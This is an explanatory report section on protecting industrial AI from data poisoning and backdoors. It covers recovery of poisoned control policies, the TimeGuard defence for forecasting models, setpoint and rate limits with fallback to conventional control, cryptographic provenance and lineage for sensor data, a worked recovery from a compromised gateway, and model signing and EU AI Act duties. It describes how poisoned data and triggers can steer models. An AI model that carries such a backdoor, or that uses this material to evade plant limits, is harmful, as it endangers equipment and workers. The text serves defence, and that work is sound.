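A policy from a poisoned simulator may need repair after it reaches the real machine. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for a group of similar systems, which might be the same compressor at ten plants. It has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** During training, each system helps a central server learn a model of how such machines respond to actions. The server's aim is a model that adapts quickly to a new machine from little data.
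2. **Diagnosis.** The owner runs the real machine briefly and adjusts the shared model to fit the results.
3. **Recovery.** The policy improves itself with runs that the adjusted model predicts, which saves further trials on the machine.

Xu and colleagues tested this with ten simulated systems. In a small grid world where the attacker had altered the slopes, the policy recovered after two episodes on the true terrain. It still recovered when the attacker had poisoned all ten systems during preparation, though slightly less well. A version that averaged what the systems had learned failed in that case.

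The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The attacker set the pole length to 0.5 in training, and the policy then had to balance poles of 0.1 to 0.9. The policy came close to the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. Without the shared model, one type of learner did worse after trying to recover than if it had kept the poisoned policy, so a repair based on too little data can add to the damage.

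The method assumes that the server and its connections are secure, so an attacker who controls the server could mislead every system at once. It also assumes that the reward calculation is known and that the real machine's readings are accurate. If a thermometer still gives false readings, the policy will adapt to them. Diagnosis also requires trial runs on real equipment, and ten failed runs cost far more on a compressor than on a simulated pole.

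### Protecting forecasters during training

In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 older backdoor defences on forecasting models and found that most gave little protection. Many evaluate a whole training window at once, so if an attacker has changed only 30% of the variables, the clean ones dominate the result. Others look for examples that the model learns unusually fast, but the forecasting models soon learned poisoned and clean windows about equally well. Methods that used a set of verified clean data helped somewhat.

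TimeGuard decides separately for each variable in each window whether to train on it. Its training loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\,\ell_{t,c}}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}$$

where *ℓ<sub>t,c</sub>* is the forecasting error for variable *c* in the window at time *t*, and *m<sub>t,c</sub>* is 1 if TimeGuard currently trusts that part of the data and 0 if it doesn't. A window with a suspicious temperature can still teach the model about pressure.

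TimeGuard uses two tests to select its first trusted data. For the first, it trains another network to predict earlier readings from later ones, and keeps the windows with small errors. Poisoned windows may have larger errors because the attacker made the false pattern follow from the trigger, but didn't necessarily make the trigger predictable from the pattern. The second test compares each window with its nearest neighbours. Poisoned windows tend to resemble each other closely, so TimeGuard keeps the windows that are least like their neighbours. It trains on windows that pass both tests, then gradually expands the trusted set to half the data.

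The table shows results against BackTime, averaged over three forecasting models. The attacker poisoned 3% of the time points and 30% of the variables. Unlike TimeGuard, PDB, the best older defence on the traffic data, needs verified clean data. A greater distance from the attacker's pattern means a less successful attack.

| Data | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard | Distance from attacker's pattern, no defence | Distance, PDB | Distance, TimeGuard |
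|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| Electricity transformer | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

The rise in clean error of under 5% given in the paper's summary holds for the traffic data, but the rise was 14% on the transformer data, the closest of the three datasets to plant equipment. TimeGuard also had almost no advantage over PDB there. Training on the traffic data took 58% longer than without a defence.

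The defence had to judge each variable separately. Without this step, the forecasts' distance from the attacker's pattern on the traffic data was only 14.9, barely more than with no defence. But a large distance doesn't show that a forecast is right, because a model that responds to the trigger with a different wrong forecast would also score well.

TimeGuard offers no certificate, and its neighbour test might exclude normal production data from a batch process. If a plant repeats the same recipe 500 times, its genuine windows also resemble each other closely.

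### Limits outside the model

A plant can also limit what a poisoned model is able to do. Help Net Security reports Hoffman's advice to check an AI system's setpoints against equipment specifications, just as control systems already check the values that operators enter. A cap on the rate of change matters too, because a sudden change can trip a plant even if the new value is safe. Let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the setpoint that the model requests and *u<sub>t</sub>* the one that the plant uses. With a maximum change of *r* per step,

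$$u_t = u_{t-1} + \min\big(r,\ \max(-r,\ a_t - u_{t-1})\big)$$

Suppose a reactor runs at 180 °C, the equipment limit is 200 °C, and an alarm sounds if the setpoint goes above 190 °C. A backdoored policy suddenly outputs a setpoint of 198 °C. If the setpoint can change by at most 0.5 °C a minute, it passes the alarm level after 20 minutes. An operator then has 16 minutes to intervene before it reaches 198 °C.

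Separate limits for each variable can miss dangerous combinations. Running a heater at 80% power may be safe at full flow but not at 20% flow, so the plant also needs a rule that ties maximum power to flow. Limiting the setpoint doesn't guarantee that the true temperature stays within the limit. If the thermometer reads 10 °C too low, an allowed setpoint of 195 °C heats the reactor to 205 °C. An emergency shutdown should therefore use its own sensor.

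*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with US and foreign partner agencies, recommends that operators be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It advises them to set thresholds for leaving AI control, such as minimum levels of performance or safety, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI system.

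A conventional controller might open a cooling valve in proportion to the temperature error. Poison in the archive can't affect it unless engineers used the same archive to design or tune it. When it takes over from the learned policy, the controller should start from the valve's current position, because a sudden jump could disturb the process. A threshold based on measured efficiency will never trigger the switch if a false power meter makes a wasteful policy look efficient.

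The vote margin could serve as another threshold, though combining voting with a conventional controller is an inference and not a tested design. A plant could follow the models when the margin is wide, such as 38 to 12, and use the conventional controller when it is close, such as 26 to 24. An attacker who could cause close votes might then force the plant out of AI control and reduce its efficiency somewhat, but could not choose the action.

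CISA also advises against letting AI control equipment without a person in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A controller that acts once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, too many for a person to review properly. The plant could require approval only for changes of more than 5 °C, but a poisoned policy could then raise the setpoint by 4 °C several times without approval. Measuring each change from the last approved setpoint would prevent this. The operator also needs information from outside the model, since a false reading on the screen can make a harmful request look reasonable. According to the guidance, operators who rely too much on AI may also lose the skill to run the equipment by hand, which they would need when the fallback is manual control.

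These limits don't correct the model. If engineers return control to a backdoored policy after an emergency shutdown, it will output the same command the next time the trigger appears.

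## What can data provenance prove about sensor data?

To repair a poisoned model, its owner has to know which data it was trained on and which earlier version to restore. Data provenance is a record of where data came from, who changed it and which models were trained on it. Engineers can protect this record with cryptography so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. But cryptography can't make a sensor reading true, so an intact record can still contain false data.

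### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a number calculated from the content of a file or record. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a 256-bit number whether the file holds one reading or ten years of them. If someone changes a stored temperature from 71 °C to 64 °C, about half of the bits in the hash change. Finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

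A hash stored next to the data gives little protection, because an attacker who changes the reading can also replace the hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. For a record *m* with hash *H*(*m*),

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, H(m)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, H(m),\, s) = \text{yes or no}$$

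A signature check passes only if the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. An attacker without the key can change the reading but can't produce a matching signature.

Signatures on single records don't reveal a deletion. If someone removes five fault records from an archive, every remaining signature is still valid. An append-only log solves this by including the previous hash in each new one:

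$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, m_i)$$

The symbol ∥ means the log joins the two before hashing them. Deleting or changing one record alters every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so every hour the plant should send the latest hash to an outside party, such as head office. An attacker could then rewrite at most the last hour of records unnoticed.

Finally, a lineage record links each result to what produced it by listing the hashes of the inputs, the program and settings, and the hash of the output. An investigator can follow these links back from a model to its data, or forward from a sensor to every model that used its readings.

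A hash can only reveal changes made after it was calculated. The NSA and its partner agencies describe two cheap attacks on datasets collected from the web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace their content, often for about $1,000 and in one case for $60. A hash of the original content, recorded when the list was compiled, exposes the swap. In the other attack, someone edits Wikipedia pages just before the site's regular snapshot. A hash of the snapshot can't expose the false edits because the snapshot already contains them.

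An engineer who hashes five years of archived plant readings today protects them from later changes, but also preserves any poisoned data already in the archive.

### One reading from sensor to model

Suppose a compressor's thermometer sends its signal along a wire to a gateway, a small computer that collects readings from older instruments. The gateway records 159.8 °F. The table shows the path of this reading into a fault detector.

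| Step | Result | What the signature covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway receives the reading | 159.8 °F | Value, sensor's serial number, time, running number | Gateway |
| Historian stores it | 159.8 °F | Latest hash of the log, once an hour | A log server separate from the historian |
| Unit conversion | 71.0 °C | Hashes of input and output, program version | Conversion program |
| Resampling | 70.8 °C, the average for that minute | Hashes of the 60 readings and the average, averaging rule | Resampling program |
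| Labelling | "Normal" | Label, hash of the readings it applies to, work order number | Technician |
| Release of the dataset | One example among thousands | List of the hashes of all files | Data engineer |
| Training | Fault detector, version 9 | Hashes of the dataset, training code, any starting model and the finished model | Training server |

The time and running number prevent an attacker from replaying an hour of recorded normal readings, with their valid signatures, during a fault.

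The gateway's signature covers the original reading of 159.8 °F, so it doesn't match the converted value of 71.0 °C. Each change to the data therefore needs a new signature from whoever made it. NSA recommends that people who revise data sign their changes. It also recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. If the plant keeps the original reading, anyone can repeat the conversion and check the result. Nobody can recalculate a label this way, and repeating a training run exactly is difficult because training usually involves random choices. For labeling and training, the plant has to trust the signer or check the work by other means.

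Signing every reading separately would be wasteful. A gateway with 40 sensors that each report once a second handles about 3.5 million readings a day. If it signs them in one-minute batches, it needs only 1,440 signatures. However, a reading can then wait unprotected in the gateway for up to a minute.

### Four ways for the data to be wrong

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats every signature as a claim by someone. A signed statement about a model gives its hash, origin or another property "as attested by identity A", and the recipient must decide whether to believe A. For the compressor, the gateway attests that it received a signal of 159.8 °F, not that the gas was actually at that temperature.

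Provenance works best against someone who alters a historian record. If an attacker changes the stored 159.8 °F to 147.2 °F, the gateway's signature no longer matches, so the owner knows the record is false but needs a copy from elsewhere to recover the true value. The protection also depends on where the keys are stored. If the historian signs its own records with a key on the same server, an attacker with an administrator's login can sign the false value too.

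Readings from a miscalibrated thermometer pass every cryptographic check because nobody has tampered with them. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too low, the gateway simply signs the low values. Finding the error takes a second instrument or an energy balance. Lineage records then show where the affected readings were used. If the last good calibration was on 10 March and a technician finds the error on 10 June, the readings from those three months are suspect, along with every model trained on them.

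A dishonest labeller can sign a false label with his own valid key. The signature makes him accountable and lets the owner compare his labels with those of his colleagues. Suppose other technicians mark 5% of recordings as faulty, while he marks only 4 of 400. His count is 3.7 standard deviations below the expected 20. He may have had healthier machines, so someone would have to recheck a sample of his recordings. If several technicians share one login, the owner can't make this comparison.

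A valid signature on a vendor's model rules out tampering between the vendor and the buyer, but not poison in the vendor's training data. An insider can also tamper with the model after training but before the vendor signs it, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If the vendor also signs a list of the model's training datasets, the buyer can check that list when someone later finds poison in a dataset.

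### Recovering from a compromised gateway

Suppose a plant discovers on 25 May that an intruder has controlled one of its gateways since 4 May. The gateway serves 40 of the plant's 400 sensors, so about 73 million readings are suspect. All of them have valid signatures, because the intruder could use the gateway's key.

The plant first stops trusting that key for anything signed after the intruder arrived. If it revoked the key only from the day of discovery, it would still accept three weeks of false readings. The intruder could also have signed false readings and backdated them to April. The plant can detect these in the log, because a reading dated 10 April should not first appear there on 12 May unless the gateway had been offline.

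Engineers then use the lineage records to trace the suspect readings to the datasets that contain them, the models trained on those datasets, and any models built from those models.

| Model | Connection to the gateway | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detector, version 8, data up to 15 April | None | Restore |
| Fault detector, version 9, data up to 10 May | Seven days of suspect readings | Withdraw and retrain |
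| Fault detector at a sister plant, fine-tuned from version 9 on local data | Inherited from version 9 | Withdraw, then fine-tune again from version 8 |
| Pump-speed policy, trained on 19 May | Rewards calculated from a power meter on the gateway | Return to the previous policy and retrain |
| Leak detector, trained in March | Engineers reset its alarm threshold on 14 May using suspect readings | Keep the model, restore the old threshold |
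| Steam-demand forecaster, trained on 19 May | None, uses sensors on other gateways | Keep, after a check of the process |

Without lineage, the sister plant would be easy to miss because its own data is clean. Further training on that data would not reliably remove a backdoor, as the transfer experiments showed. Without lineage, the plant might also withdraw the steam-demand forecaster just because of its date.

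The forecaster still needs checking because a controller that relied on a sensor behind the compromised gateway may have run the plant abnormally for three weeks. The other sensors would have recorded this accurately, but their data from that period would be a poor example of normal operation.

The right version to restore is the newest one with no suspect data in its ancestry. Here that is version 8, but the intrusion may have started earlier than investigators think, because they know only the earliest trace they have found. If they later find one from 13 April, version 8 becomes suspect too, and the plant needs version 7. It should therefore keep several old versions and their datasets, not just the latest backup.

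Version 8 also does not account for changes since mid-April. If a technician recalibrated several sensors on 28 April, version 8 may raise false alarms until its replacement is ready. A controller in the same position could switch to conventional control in the meantime.

To train version 10, engineers could leave out only the 40 suspect channels for those three weeks, but a detector that compares channels would then have gaps in its training data. Leaving out all 400 channels for that period is simpler and safer, and removes 21 days, or about 6% of a year's data. If those days contain the only recorded example of a rare fault, engineers could look for another source, such as a technician's handheld measurements.

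The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity for signing models. At the first, a signature protects the finished file. At the second, linked signatures connect a model to the models and data it came from. The third adds detailed statements about how the developers made the model, and software can check these statements automatically before the model runs. Recovery as described here needs at least the second level. The coalition's paper recommends lineage for tracing compromised data after an incident but doesn't report a trial of such recovery, so it is unknown how well it works with a real plant's incomplete records.

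### What the security agencies recommend

The May 2025 guidance on AI data security from NSA and its partners includes most of these measures. The agencies recommend signing the original data and every revision, keeping a signed, append-only record of changes, and signing each dataset when it enters the organisation. They also recommend signature methods that can withstand attacks by quantum computers, which makes sense for plant archives that engineers may still use in twenty years.

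Before each training run, the owner should also check the certificate of the database that holds the training data. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. For a plant that retrains on a schedule, aborting usually means that the old model stays in use a little longer. But if the plant always aborts after a failed check, a saboteur could corrupt one record before every run and keep the model from ever adapting to real drift. Restoring the damaged records from a verified copy would let training continue.

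In their guidance, the agencies ask outside suppliers of models and data to certify that their training data contains no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this assurance considerably, since a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. The agencies also suggest that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results, which would give a buyer more information.

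The December 2025 principles for operational technology from CISA and its partners focus on who controls the data. Owners should know where their training data is stored, keep it under their organisation's control, and manage who can view or change it. They should also find out how AI vendors use it, particularly through cloud services or from abroad.

Vendors should disclose where their products use AI, where the models run and which suppliers they come from. The agencies suggest writing this requirement into contracts, along with the owner's right to switch AI features off. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A customer whose encoder was trained on a poisoned dataset would depend on such a notice.

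The principles also favour pushing data out of the plant network over letting an AI system access the network to fetch it. Where data must go to the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers. The main purpose is to stop attackers from using the AI system to get into the plant. One-way transfer also helps against poisoning, because an attacker who breaks into the cloud copy can't use that link to change the original data in the plant's historian. Engineers can then compare the copy with the original. One-way transfer doesn't protect against false readings that originate inside the plant.

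CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place helps thieves plan a more precise attack on the process. A complete lineage database carries the same risk because it would show them which sensors feed which models, so it needs at least as much protection as the historian.

Both documents are advice, and neither obliges a plant to do anything.

### Signed models and bills of materials

Model signing is more developed than the signing of sensor data. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for it. The signer lists every file belonging to a model, along with its hash, and signs the list. The files can include parameters, settings and datasets. A buyer recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list, so the check fails if even one settings file has been replaced.

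The chip company NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, has built a prototype with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models during upload. Both accounts come from the developers themselves. They show that signing large models is practical, but not how many buyers check the signatures.

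A bill of materials for AI is a list of the parts in an AI system, much like the ingredients on a food packet. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 suggested fields for such a list. The most useful ones against poisoning are:

- the hash of each dataset and model,
- where each dataset came from, including how people collected, cleaned and labelled it,
- which other dataset it derives from, if any,
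- which earlier model the developers fine-tuned, and
- the signature of whoever wrote the list.

With these fields, a plant could trace a poisoned dataset to a vendor's model without seeing the data. The fields don't specifically cover a sensor's serial number, calibration date or sampling rate, so even a complete list might not help with a miscalibrated thermometer. A plant would need to ask for those details separately.

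The working group states that the fields are not mandatory and that such a list doesn't secure a supply chain by itself. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that an optional list can't serve as a minimum standard, and that fields such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. The widely used formats SPDX and CycloneDX can already store information about models and datasets. But there is no broad agreement on what a list must contain, and Friedman and Leiserson call practical use "nascent". They know of more than one major contractor that claims to make such lists internally, possibly because it expects government requirements.

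### Signing on old equipment

The provenance record is usually weakest at its beginning, because many instruments and controllers can't sign data. Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few plants use them. CISA interviewed owners and operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors to find out why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the results.

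Cost was one of the main obstacles. Operators said upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did, sometimes plus licence fees. They also have to train staff and manage the certificates that link each key to a device. Most found this difficult and needed outside help. Responsibility is often unclear because operators look after the devices while security teams look after the certificates.

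Operators also worried about delays and lost messages. Some protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and a slow device might not sign them in time. An expired certificate could cause the system to drop a critical safety message.

These two problems matter less for training data. A controller can act on an unsigned reading at once while a gateway signs a copy for the archive a minute later. If a certificate has expired, the archive can set the data aside for review without affecting the process. A plant where signing control messages is impractical may therefore still be able to sign its archived data, although this is an inference that the interviews didn't test.

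Provenance needs only a signature, and a device can sign a message and still send it in readable form. Many operators also mistakenly assumed that secure communication always means encryption, which would make network faults harder to trace.

Putting a gateway in front of old devices, as in the compressor example, is cheaper than replacing them. One gateway can cover dozens of instruments, but according to Help Net Security, it protects only the part of the network it covers. An attacker can still tamper with the wire from the thermometer to the gateway, and a compromised gateway can falsify the readings of every instrument connected to it. With sensors that sign their own readings, a break-in would affect only one instrument at a time, but the plant would have many more keys to manage. The interviews give no cost per sensor for either approach.

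### Legal duties and industrial standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which explicitly mentions data poisoning, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The article therefore covers a falsified archive of sensor data and a poisoned encoder from a vendor. For systems that keep learning in use, it also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

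Article 15 doesn't prescribe signatures, logs or any other method. Annex IV is more specific. Friedman and Leiserson explain that it requires technical documentation of training datasets, their provenance and the testing procedures, but not a bill of materials. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that following the voluntary G7 list could help companies meet some of these duties.

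The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Many models in a plant will probably fall outside these categories. A detector that only helps schedule bearing replacements is unlikely to count as a safety component. The Act's introductory text also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which seems to exempt most of the attack detectors in the poisoning experiments. But it lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components.

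Industrial standards barely cover training data. CISA notes that current international AI standards are written mainly for ordinary office and data-centre systems, but it points plant owners to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, including TR 104 048, on data supply chain security. IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, covers access control and the integrity of messages and stored information. Following it makes a plant's historian harder to alter, but its system requirements date from 2013 and don't require plants to record which models were trained on the data.
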